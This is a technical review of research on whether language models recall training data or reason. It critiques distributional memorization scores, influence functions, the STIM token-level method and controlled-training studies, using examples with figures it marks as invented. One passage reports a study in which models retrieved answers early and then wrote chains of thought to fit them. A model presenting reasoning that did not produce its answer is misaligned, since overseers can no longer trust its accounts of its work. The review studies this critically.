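C(x, y) is how often the input phrase x and the output phrase y appear in the same document, and C(x) is how often x appears. Counting by document can link two phrases that are far apart, which infini-gram's prediction cannot do. The paper also records the probability the language model gave to y, given the question and the correct answer up to y.

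Distributional memorization is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of values, which compares their ranks. The following example uses invented figures.

| Input phrase and output phrase | C(x) | C(x, y) | Conditional frequency | Model's probability | Frequency rank | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital of France, Paris | 20,000 | 14,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
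| author of Hamlet, Shakespeare | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| largest planet, Jupiter | 8,000 | 3,200 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| discovered radium, Marie Curie | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| currency of Bhutan, ngultrum | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n items and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

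The model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that appear more often with the question's phrase in the corpus. Five items are too few to conclude much, because 1 in 15 random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.8. A real test uses many more pairs.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, they also tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

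| Task | Correlation with corpus frequency | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions | Strongest, above 0.35 with three-token phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 with three-token phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Weaker with three-token phrases, similar with five-token ones | Falls |
| WMT, translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
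| GSM8K, word problems | Not significant | Model and corpus rankings disagree more |

Larger models were more accurate on every task, but the correlation grew only on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues concluded that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning. The factual result makes sense, since a model usually cannot infer who wrote a book unless that fact appeared in its training text.

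The reasoning result is much weaker. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain. Wang and colleagues defined distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model producing nonsense could score high on it. When larger models moved further from the corpus frequencies, they may have become slightly better at reasoning, or they may only have made more varied errors. Accuracy on GSM8K was also too low to show a trend in the frequency comparison, so the researchers had to measure how similar the models' written solutions were to the correct ones.

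A test that varied the wording of the prompts has the same weakness. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to make their wording more or less common in the pretraining corpus. OLMo 7B answered 36.4 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8 percent with the rare wording. On GSM8K, all five models tested did better with the rare wording, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points and with scores below 8 percent. Differences that small are weak evidence, especially with a single pair of prompts for each task.

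In the MMLU results, grouping questions by frequency also partly grouped them by subject, a clear case of the difficulty confound. Small models did worst on questions with about 150 related phrase pairs in the corpus, scoring below 10 percent when guessing would give 25. The researchers found more reasoning and mathematics problems among these questions than among the others.

Even a perfect measurement of distributional memorization would be somewhat ambiguous, because it uses only ranks. A model that gives five correct answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 could have the same correlation as one that gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, even though only the first model succeeds on both rare and common material.

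### Which documents affected an answer

A high count shows that material was available, but a model may not have learned much from it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the documents that actually affected an answer. Measuring this directly, as in counterfactual memorization, would mean retraining the model without each document. Influence functions instead estimate how the probability of the answer would change:

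influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L for the model's error in predicting the document. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. A document gets a high score if learning to predict it changes the parameters in a way that also makes the answer more probable.

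Suppose a model has one parameter. Raising it reduces the error on a document at a rate of 2 and increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5, so giving the document slightly more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. They included only the feed-forward parts of each layer and left out attention, which carries information between positions in the text. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. To check the method, they removed high-scoring documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed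 the same number of documents at random.

Computing scores for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. They used two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

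| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55 | 30 |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in those documents | 7.4 | 0 |
| Slope questions with the method in the 100 most influential documents | 80 | 100 |

*Percentage of questions, from Ruis and colleagues. For the 7B model, they describe two reasoning questions with answers, which would be 5 percent of 40.*

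The influential documents for slope questions included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and textbook problems that use the same formula. Documents that influenced the answer to one question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type, but this was mostly not true of the factual questions. An explanation of slopes can help with any pair of points, while a document about Mount Everest may help with only one question.

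Ruis and colleagues report very small p-values for these correlations, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would be highly significant. Their control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, are more convincing because most showed no correlation in influence. Similar wording therefore cannot explain most of the effect, though the researchers found that the format of the written steps explained some of it.

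The answers missing from the influential documents are weaker evidence against recall, since many may not have been in the sample at all. In part of the sample, the researchers found at least one intermediate result for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three intermediate results.

Recall could also explain the arithmetic results. To calculate (7 − 4) × 7, a model could recall that 7 − 4 = 3 after training on thousands of documents that contain it. Removing any one of them would make almost no difference, so none would need a high influence score. Counterfactual memorization has the same problem with texts that have many copies. Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, but this would fit either a general procedure or the recall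 of very common steps.

They also considered whether reasoning might instead depend on rare documents missing from their sample. They thought this unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant and because simple arithmetic should not depend on rare text. This is a good argument for the tasks they tested. But they chose tasks on which the models were at least 80 percent accurate, so the results do not show how a model answers when it has barely learned the procedure.

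### Vocabulary and the course of training

More recent work has measured frequency for whole tests. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a test with those in a corpus by calculating

U = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are w and P(w) is the share of the corpus's words that are w. A lower value means that the test uses words that are more common in the corpus. If a word's frequency rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 250,000, its log term falls by two bits. If it makes up 1 percent of the test, U falls by 0.02 bits.

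The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on several corpora. On the ten main tests, models trained on corpora with a lower U were generally more accurate. The corpora also differed in topic and quality, so the researchers filtered documents within a single corpus while keeping the amount of training fixed. They ranked the documents by how well their words matched seven tests and discarded the worst matches.

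For a corpus called DCLM, accuracy on those seven tests rose with each stricter filter, by about 14 points per bit. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the filter had not simply selected better documents. Contamination explains only a small part of the gain. In one comparison, the filtered data raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and still raised it by 3.4 points after the researchers removed training documents that overlapped with the tests.

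This is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing models and corpora, because the researchers changed the training data. But documents with matching words are likely to contain relevant facts and arguments too, so the experiment does not show that the models recalled particular wording. The models also chose the most probable option without writing a chain of thought. U did not correctly rank corpora on MathQA, an arithmetic test, which suggests that familiar vocabulary is not enough for arithmetic.

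*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' probabilities with the frequencies of one- to five-token phrases at different points in pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, similarly tracked distributional memorization by correlating models' probabilities with infini-gram's predictions on TriviaQA. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation rose during an early phase, peaked, then stayed level or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the peak.

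Li and colleagues see this as a separation between memorizing short phrases and learning longer-range relationships. Wang and colleagues, however, found that distributional memorization was strongest on TriviaQA and increased with model size. The results probably differ because the two groups measured frequency differently. For TriviaQA, 89 percent of infini-gram's predictions used a context of five tokens or fewer. In a question about which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics, the last few tokens before the answer might be the same as for any other year. Wang and colleagues' phrase pairs can link the answer to an earlier part of the question. When they used infini-gram to measure distributional memorization instead, it also fell in larger models.

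The later gain in accuracy, after short-phrase memorization plateaus, could therefore still come from recall rather than inference. Connecting the 1936 Olympics with Berlin requires a long-range association, but it can still be a memorized fact.

### Frequent answers and frequent methods

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how often a particular answer appears from how often a method appears. A thousand copies of "23 × 18 = 414" mainly help a model answer that question, while a thousand different worked multiplications can also help it answer questions that none of them contain.

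Differences in the models' skill may explain why Razeghi and colleagues found such large frequency effects while Ruis and colleagues found signs of shared procedures. GPT-J got only about a third of its products right, whereas the Command R models were reliable on the tasks chosen for them. A poorly learned procedure may work only for familiar numbers, and recall can supply some answers when the procedure fails. As the procedure improves, the frequency of a particular problem should matter less. This is consistent with the decades-to-years result, the smaller effect of task frequency in o1-preview, and the absence of a clear name-frequency effect in MemoReason.

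With a public corpus, we could test this more directly by choosing multiplication problems that are equally difficult and use only common numbers, then comparing accuracy on those that appear in the corpus with their answers and those that don't. A difference in accuracy would point to recall. If there were no difference, the model would probably be using a procedure, even if it had learned that procedure from very common examples. Search tools can miss answers written in words or in another format, so experiments such as those in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) change the frequencies in the training data instead.

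## Scoring each step of a written reasoning chain for memorization

Distributional memorization gives one score for a whole task, but a model may compute most steps of a solution and recall only one. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores individual tokens. At a given point in a chain of thought, its method, STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization), compares the model's probabilities for the next token with counts from a public corpus.

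In one of their examples, a single wrong token leads to a wrong final answer. Rick kills 10 wolves and 15 cougars one night. The next day, he kills three fewer cougars than the night before and three times as many wolves as cougars. That makes 12 cougars and 36 wolves on the second day, and 73 animals in total. The model wrote 3 instead of 12 when calculating the number of wolves, getting 3 × 3 = 9. The rest of its arithmetic was correct (9 + 12 = 21 and 25 + 21 = 46), but its answer was 27 too low.

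Scoring the whole solution would mix this token with dozens of harmless ones. Later mistakes often follow from the first, so Li and colleagues analyzed only the first faulty step in each chain. This makes sense for the models they tested, which wrote short solutions. But reasoning models often check their earlier work, so an early mistake is less likely to reach the final answer.

### Three scores for one token

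STIM ranks the model's 20 most probable tokens at a given point by probability, then ranks them again by how often each one appears with part of the preceding text in the corpus. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. STIM calculates it three times, using a different part of the preceding text each time.

| Score | Part of the text | Count for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
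| Local | The longest run of tokens just before the target that occurs in the corpus together with the target | How often the candidate follows that run |
| Mid-range | Five tokens from the model's own answer so far | How often the candidate appears near them, on average |
| Long-range | Five tokens from the question | How often the candidate appears near them |

To choose the five tokens, the researchers used LERG, a method that changes parts of the text and estimates how much each part affects the target. For the mid-range score, they first looked for the shortest stretch of the answer that still led the model to write the same token without seeing the question. The token's overall score is the highest of the three, and the source of that score is the dominant source.

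*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) gives a factual example of the kind of association the long-range score should detect. A model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By a measure of how much two terms overlap in text, "computer scientist" was about eight times as closely associated with the wrong answer as with the right one.

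In an example from Li and colleagues, the model miscounted the fruit "pitanga" in a list, writing that it was "appearing 5 times". The local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. The table shows a similar case with only five candidates and invented figures. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Count after "appearing" | Count near words in the answer | Count near words in the question |
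|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 (1) | 900 (2) | 500 (3) | 40 (4) |
| 6 | 0.30 (2) | 700 (3) | 800 (1) | 70 (2) |
| 4 | 0.10 (3) | 1,000 (1) | 200 (5) | 90 (1) |
| 7 | 0.06 (4) | 400 (4) | 600 (2) | 20 (5) |
| 8 | 0.02 (5) | 300 (5) | 300 (4) | 50 (3) |

For the local score, the differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. The correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

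The squares add up to 14 for the mid-range score and 18 for the long-range score, which gives correlations of 0.3 and 0.1. The overall score is therefore 0.7, and the dominant source is local.

In this example, the most frequent continuation is 4, but the model wrote 5. The score measures how well the two rankings agree across all the candidates, so the token the model wrote has limited influence on it. With 20 candidates, that token could be the rarest of them in the corpus, and the score would still be 0.71 if the other 19 were in the same order on both lists. The ranks also don't reflect the model's confidence. A model that had computed the answer and gave 5 a probability of 0.999 would get the same 0.7, as long as the remaining candidates stayed in the same order.

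### Common and rare versions of four tasks

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B Instruct on word problems from GSM8K, formulas taken from the GSM8K solutions, counting fruits in a list, and capitalizing book titles. They made long-tail versions of each task.

The rare versions of the word problems and formulas used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers. Each larger number was the original multiplied by one prime between 10 and 30, plus another prime from that range. With 11 and 17, for example, 220 + 23 − 80 becomes 2,437 + 270 − 897. The decimals were the numbers divided by 100. The rare version of the counting task used rarer fruits or lists of more than 20 items. In the capitalization task, the common version required normal title format, and the rare version required a capital only at the start of the last word.

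| Task | Common, with steps | Long-tail, with steps | Common, answer only | Long-tail, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Formulas | 89.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Capitalization | 26.7 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |

*Percentage of correct answers, from Li and colleagues. They left out word problems without steps because accuracy was too poor.*

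They took the drops in the first three tasks as a sign that models rely heavily on memorization. But difficulty is a confound in all three, because larger numbers, binary arithmetic and longer lists are harder as well as rarer. Even a list of common fruits counted as long-tail if it had more than 20 items.

Some of the new word problems probably made little sense. In one original problem, James buys 10 CDs at 40 percent off. If the researchers changed every number by their rules, the discount would rise to more than 450 percent in one version, and James would buy a tenth of a CD in another. The templates in GSM-Symbolic had conditions to prevent this. The fall from 82.0 to 25.6 percent reflects rarity, difficulty and odd questions together, and the pooled figure cannot separate them.

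Capitalization is the only task where the long-tail version seems easier to do step by step, because the model only has to find the last word and capitalize it. For a normal title, it has to decide about every word, and style guides disagree about words such as "with" and "from". The worked example in the prompt tells the model to leave short conjunctions in lower case, but doesn't say what to do with prepositions like these. Li and colleagues suggest that the model recalled well-known titles when it answered directly, and that writing out the steps interfered with this recall. That could explain the fall from 87.5 to 26.7 percent on common titles, but the model could also have followed a different title style once it considered each word separately.

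### Do written steps widen the gap?

Li and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought widens the accuracy gap between common and long-tail inputs. For formulas, the gap was 22.0 points without steps and 50.5 points with them. But the model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on long-tail formulas with steps (56 percent) than without them (66 percent). The odds of a right answer fell by a factor of about 4 without steps and 14 with them, so the gap is again larger with steps. Whether steps widen the gap therefore depends on the measure, and the amplifier claim about GPT-5's chess had a similar problem.

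Written steps raised accuracy from 33.3 to 89.8 percent on common formulas and from 11.3 to 39.3 percent on long-tail ones. The 28-point increase on unusual numbers is hard to explain by recall of whole answers. In the counting task, the gap between common and long-tail lists widened on every measure, but only because steps helped slightly on common lists and hurt slightly on long-tail ones. In the capitalization task, written steps changed the common version from easier than the long-tail version to harder.

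More reasoning can still lead to more recall. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether leading models reproduce published measurements of molecules digit for digit. It found significant retrieval in 89 of 264 cases in its main tests, but in only 47 when the models reasoned as little as possible. The cause is unclear. But in the GSM8K experiment by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, models repeated old answers less often when they wrote out their steps. These results are compatible, because a long chain can give a model more chances to retrieve a measurement it cannot compute, but also let it compute an answer it would otherwise have guessed or remembered.

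### Finding the faulty step

For each version of each task, Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones. They scored every step from 0 to 1 with VersaPRM, a model other researchers had trained to judge reasoning. In each wrong answer, they treated the first step that scored below 0.9 as the first faulty step, skipping filler such as "Let's verify". They dropped wrong answers that had no such step. In each right answer, they took the lowest-scoring step for comparison. GPT-4o then picked out the wrong tokens in each faulty step.

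To show that VersaPRM was reliable, the researchers noted that GPT-4o failed to find a wrong token in at most 2.5 percent of the steps. This is weak support, because the prompt described the step as wrong and required GPT-4o to choose at least one token. A model following these instructions would name a token even if the step was correct.

Some of the comparison steps, which come from right answers, may contain errors too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites several studies in which models reached right answers through wrong steps, and points out that a program cannot reliably check steps written in ordinary language. Li and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring step in each right answer, which is the step most likely to be wrong.

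A wrong answer also doesn't always come from a wrong step. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 incorrect reasoning traces from counting tasks. In 434 (62 percent), the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described the task without doing any arithmetic, and others used a number that had appeared before the counting began. If OLMo 2 behaves similarly, finding the first faulty step in a counting problem may not explain why the answer was wrong.

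### The reversal between common and rare inputs

Memorization scores were higher for word problems and formulas than for counting and capitalization. In every task except counting, they were also higher on rare inputs than on common ones. Li and colleagues expected this to surprise readers, since a model has more to recall for common inputs. They attribute it to the model falling back on familiar patterns that don't fit the unfamiliar material.

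On common inputs, steps from right answers had higher memorization scores than steps from wrong answers, but on long-tail inputs the reverse was true. Li and colleagues conclude that memorized patterns help when the input resembles the training text and cause errors when it doesn't.

They repeated the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with word problems and capitalization, and found the same pattern.

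| Average score, OLMo 2 7B | Common | Long-tail |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.430 | 0.482 |
| Capitalization | 0.346 | 0.415 |
| Right answers, both tasks | 0.392 | 0.443 |
| Wrong answers, both tasks | 0.356 | 0.468 |

*From Li and colleagues.*

The differences behind the reversal are small, at 0.036 on common inputs and 0.025 on long-tail ones. Scores were higher on long-tail inputs for both right and wrong answers, so even successful steps followed corpus frequencies more closely there. The baseline for these averages is also above zero, because the highest of three independent correlations over 20 candidates would average about 0.19 even if the counts were unrelated to the model's probabilities.

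The reversal could arise even if recall caused none of the errors. In ordinary word problems, the right numbers tend to be common ones, so a right answer is often also a frequent answer. The long-tail versions use deliberately unusual numbers, so the two coincide less often. A model that fails to compute an unusual number may choose among plausible numbers partly by how common they are. This matches the Bayesian account of the cipher errors, in which the prior matters more when the model extracts less from the input.

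In that case, a high score would be a symptom of a failed computation. Li and colleagues instead attribute the error to a familiar pattern displacing the right answer. We could test between the two explanations by weakening the familiar pattern, for example by rewording the text just before the number. The model should then produce the right answer if the pattern had displaced a computation it could do, and some other wrong number if the computation had failed.

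### Which part of the text dominates

Local patterns were the most common dominant source of wrong tokens in every task.

| Task | Inputs | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Common | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| Word problems | Long-tail | 47.4 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| Formulas | Common | 51.7 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Formulas | Long-tail | 44.3 | 25.3 | 30.4 |
| Counting | Common | 52.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
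| Counting | Long-tail | 66.3 | 20.7 | 13.0 |
| Capitalization | Common | 64.7 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Capitalization | Long-tail | 64.9 | 18.5 | 16.6 |

*Percentage of wrong tokens for which each source had the highest score, from Li and colleagues.*

Li and colleagues describe local memorization as "leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens", but the table does not establish causation. It shows which of three correlations was highest, and the highest can still be weak. It also covers only wrong tokens. If local patterns were dominant for 67 percent of the right tokens too, their dominance would not explain why some tokens were wrong.

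The definition of the local score also raises it. The run of preceding tokens has to occur in the corpus together with the token the model wrote, which is always the top candidate because the researchers had the model choose the most probable token each time. Suppose the longest run occurs only once in the corpus's trillions of tokens, and none of the other 19 candidates ever follows it. The written token then ranks first on both lists and the others tie for second in the corpus ranking. This gives a correlation of 0.38, which is close to the averages in the 7B results.

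The other two scores have no such guarantee, and their counts are noisier. Li and colleagues used the search tool infini-gram, which normally counts two terms together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. It also samples very common terms, which surely affects the counts for single digits. Such noise tends to weaken a correlation, which would make local patterns look more dominant than they are.

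For word problems, the local share fell by 20 points on long-tail inputs. In the 7B model, it fell from 57.1 to 42.3 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the model stops using local patterns when they no longer work and may switch to more structured reasoning. But most of the lost share in the larger model went to the mid-range score, which is also supposed to measure memorization. The drop in the local share could also come from the measurement, because an unusual number in the preceding text breaks up the phrases that the local score depends on.

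### Predicting the wrong token

Li and colleagues also tested whether STIM could locate errors. They ranked the tokens in each faulty step by overall score and checked whether GPT-4o had marked the top ones as wrong.

| Task | Top token is wrong | Chance | Precision for top three | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 45.5 | 15.8 | 57.2 | 29.8 |
| Formulas | 41.0 | 20.9 | 60.5 | 38.5 |
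| Counting | 21.0 | 10.1 | 41.7 | 23.2 |
| Capitalization | 17.2 | 10.0 | 42.7 | 26.6 |
| All tasks | 31.2 | 14.2 | 50.5 | 29.5 |

*Percentages from Li and colleagues. Precision for the top three is the number of wrong tokens among them, divided by three or by the number of wrong tokens in the step if that is smaller.*

STIM was about twice as good as chance at finding wrong tokens overall, and almost three times as good on word problems. But the token it picked was actually correct more than two-thirds of the time, so Li and colleagues reasonably recommend it as a first filter rather than a final judgment.

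Random choice is a very weak baseline, though. The prompt for GPT-4o includes an example step from a binary problem: "Rick killed 11 * 1111 = 12221 wolves today", where the wrong tokens are 1111 and 12221. Choosing at random among the nine words, numbers and symbols would find a wrong token 22 percent of the time, and choosing among only the three numbers would find one 67 percent of the time. STIM may beat chance partly because it gives higher scores to numbers, where most arithmetic errors occur. A fairer test would compare STIM with simple rules, such as choosing the number after the equals sign or the token about which the model was least certain.

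Dividing the score into three sources adds little here. When Li and colleagues used each score separately, the top token was wrong in 29.8 percent of steps for the local score, 28.8 percent for mid-range and 30.9 percent for long-range. The maximum of the three gave 31.4 percent in the same analysis. For formulas, the long-range score did better than the maximum.

The published figures are also inconsistent with the paper's definitions. Precision and recall should be identical when only the top token counts, because both measure whether that token is wrong. But the paper reports a precision of 31.2 percent and a recall of 28.8 percent, and the two chance levels also differ. The calculation must have differed from the definitions in some way, though the discrepancy is too small to erase the advantage over chance.

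### Frequent answers and computed answers

A correlation with frequency does not show that a model recalled anything. For example, 12 is probably the most frequent continuation of "15 − 3 =" in the corpus because it is correct. A model that subtracts and a model that recalls the equation would both rank 12 first.

A model would reach the lowest possible training error if its probabilities exactly matched how often each token follows a given context in the training text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the probabilities of Pythia models with those frequencies in the Pile. The match was nearly perfect for a fifth of the contexts in a sample that deliberately included many repeated phrases, and it generally improved with model size and further training. A high STIM score could therefore simply mean that the model had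 learned its training text well.

The match was worse for rare contexts. In the worst-matching tenth of contexts, the median context occurred only twice in the corpus. The 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over many plausible continuations instead of copying what followed in those few cases. Even frequent contexts could match badly if many different tokens might follow. STIM's local score looks for the longest matching phrase, which will often be rare, so it may rely on counts where they are least informative about the model.

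A wrong answer can also come from computation. In the binary example, 12221 is the product of 11 and 1111 in decimal, while the binary product is 101101. The model most likely multiplied correctly but in decimal instead of binary, since few texts can contain that equation. Another example from Li and colleagues contains the correct binary number, 10010110, but converts it to 180 instead of 150. They attribute this error to long-range memorization because 180 appears relatively often near tokens from the question, but the model could just as well have made a mistake in the conversion.

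Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Measuring AI Reasoning* calls predictions based on learned co-occurrence "comprehension" rather than "memorization", and STIM's mid-range and long-range scores measure this co-occurrence. Recall and inference can also operate together. Du, Mondorf and colleagues found in *Reason to Rote* that models trained on some wrong labels still computed a problem's intermediate results while retrieving the memorized wrong label. Assigning each token a single dominant source cannot represent this mixture.

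Researchers could use the data that STIM collects for a more direct test, by checking whether each wrong number was more frequent in that context than the right number. If it usually was, even after matching for size and difficulty, that would be much better evidence that familiar text caused the errors.

### The wrong corpus

Li and colleagues describe Dolma 1.7 as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, and their published code, INK-USC's *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, searches it by default. But according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), Dolma 1.7 supplied only about 107 billion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, or less than 3 percent. These were mainly academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. About 3.7 trillion tokens came from DCLM, a different collection of web pages.

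A mismatch between the text used for counting and the model's training text may not matter much for short, common phrases, because two large collections of web text will usually rank them similarly. It matters more for long phrases and rare fruits. If a model's probabilities follow counts from text it mostly didn't train on, a high score may reflect general patterns of English rather than memory of particular documents.

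The most serious omission is in mathematics. Early versions of OLMo 2 did poorly on GSM8K, so Walsh and colleagues prepared extra material for a later stage of training, drawing on about 10.7 billion tokens of mathematical text, nearly all of it synthetic, and on the GSM8K training problems. They do not list any of this as coming from Dolma 1.7. The model therefore trained on problems very similar to the common word problems, and STIM's counts probably missed most of them. This extra training may also have widened the gap between the common word problems and the binary ones.

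This would be fairly easy to fix, because infini-gram has an index of the 13B model's own training data. A repeat would also have to account for a difference in tokenizers. The index uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, while OLMo 2 can treat a number such as 180 as one token. A search for "appearing 5" can therefore also count "appearing 57". *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) treats its own infini-gram counts as approximate because of this mismatch. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* avoids much of the problem by counting whole words.

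STIM would also benefit from a control like the one Cooper and colleagues used for verbatim memorization. They scored almost 5,000 passages that were absent from the training data and set their threshold so that only about 0.08 percent of such passages would pass. Researchers could calculate STIM scores from a corpus of similar text that the model had definitely not seen. If the real training corpus gave higher scores, only the difference would point to memory of that corpus.

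Both models in the study come from the same family and learned from largely the same data, so the 7B results are not an independent replication. Nobody else seems to have published one. The researchers rejected Pythia, the other main option, because it did poorly on GSM8K. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a newer candidate that also has public training data and includes versions that write long chains of thought. As of March 2026, infini-gram offered no public search of that data, so researchers would have had to build an index first.

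### Tracing a token without a corpus

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each word in the context raises or lowers the probability of a fixed response, compared with a version in which the words are masked. In tests where a model had to use a fact hidden in a long text, it identified 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than an earlier method. A method like this could replace LERG in STIM for finding which earlier words a token depends on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LERG may miss some influences, although using an alternative made little difference in their check of 20 examples per task.

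Words in the question can also affect an answer indirectly, through the steps in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through all the text the model has generated so far. In one math problem, this identified every important sentence of the question, while measuring only direct influence on the answer missed two. STIM's long-range score can similarly miss the influence of a number from the question if the number acts mainly through an earlier step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes parts of a chain one at a time and fits equations that describe how each part depends on those before it. It found signs that four reasoning models refer back to the question in the middle and later stages of their reasoning.

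Wrong numbers remain hard to explain even with these tools. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines why a model produced a wrong token instead of the right one. For many errors on the MATH competition problems, neither the words of the prompt nor a map of the model's internal states clearly explained the mistake. The paper suggests that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons.

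None of these methods uses corpus counts. They can show that a token depended on the 15 in a question, but the model might have subtracted from that 15 or used it to retrieve a familiar equation. STIM's counts show what was familiar but not whether the model used it. A combined test could choose steps where the familiar number differs from the right one, change the relevant number in the question, and check whether the model's output changes with it.

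Even a combined test could miss recall that produces no wrong token. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) studied models that had seen some problems before reinforcement learning on them. After that training, in about half of the cases, the model seemed to retrieve the answer early and then write a chain of thought to fit it. Every step in such a chain could be correct without having helped produce the answer.

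## Training models on data of known make-up

A researcher who controls a model's training can change how often an item appears in the data while keeping the test questions the same. If two models differ only in their training data, and the gap between their results is larger than the gap between repeated runs, the data caused it. Perturbation tests cannot establish this, because they change the question and leave the training as it was. Corpus counts and token scores can show that a model's answers follow the frequencies in its training text, but not what the model would have answered if those frequencies had been different.

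The main drawback is scale. Pretraining a leading model again for each version of a corpus would cost too much, so most of these experiments use small models, artificial tasks or a short extra stage of training. A small model may use a shortcut where a larger one would have learned the procedure, and an artificial task may have so little variety that a model can do well without learning the procedure.

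### France and Brazil

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues studied questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The OLMo 2 pretraining corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but France covers about 0.55 million square kilometers and Brazil 8.51 million. A model that picks the more frequent name, or the name mentioned first in the question, will answer France, while a model that compares the areas will answer Brazil.

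To separate these strategies, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. At regular points in training, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first country = a + b × log(n₁/n₂) + c × log(v₁/v₂)

Here n is how often the training text has mentioned a country so far, and v is its true area. The constant a captures any preference for the first or second position. With France first, the base-10 logarithms are 0.50 for mentions and −1.19 for area. The table shows the formula's results for three sets of invented coefficients.

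| Strategy | a | b | c | Chance of "France", France first | Chance of "France", Brazil first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Position | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| True area | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3% | 3% |

The researchers measured each term's importance by removing it and checking how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. If the regression predicts 90 percent of choices with all three terms and 72 percent without area, the importance of area is 18 percentage points.

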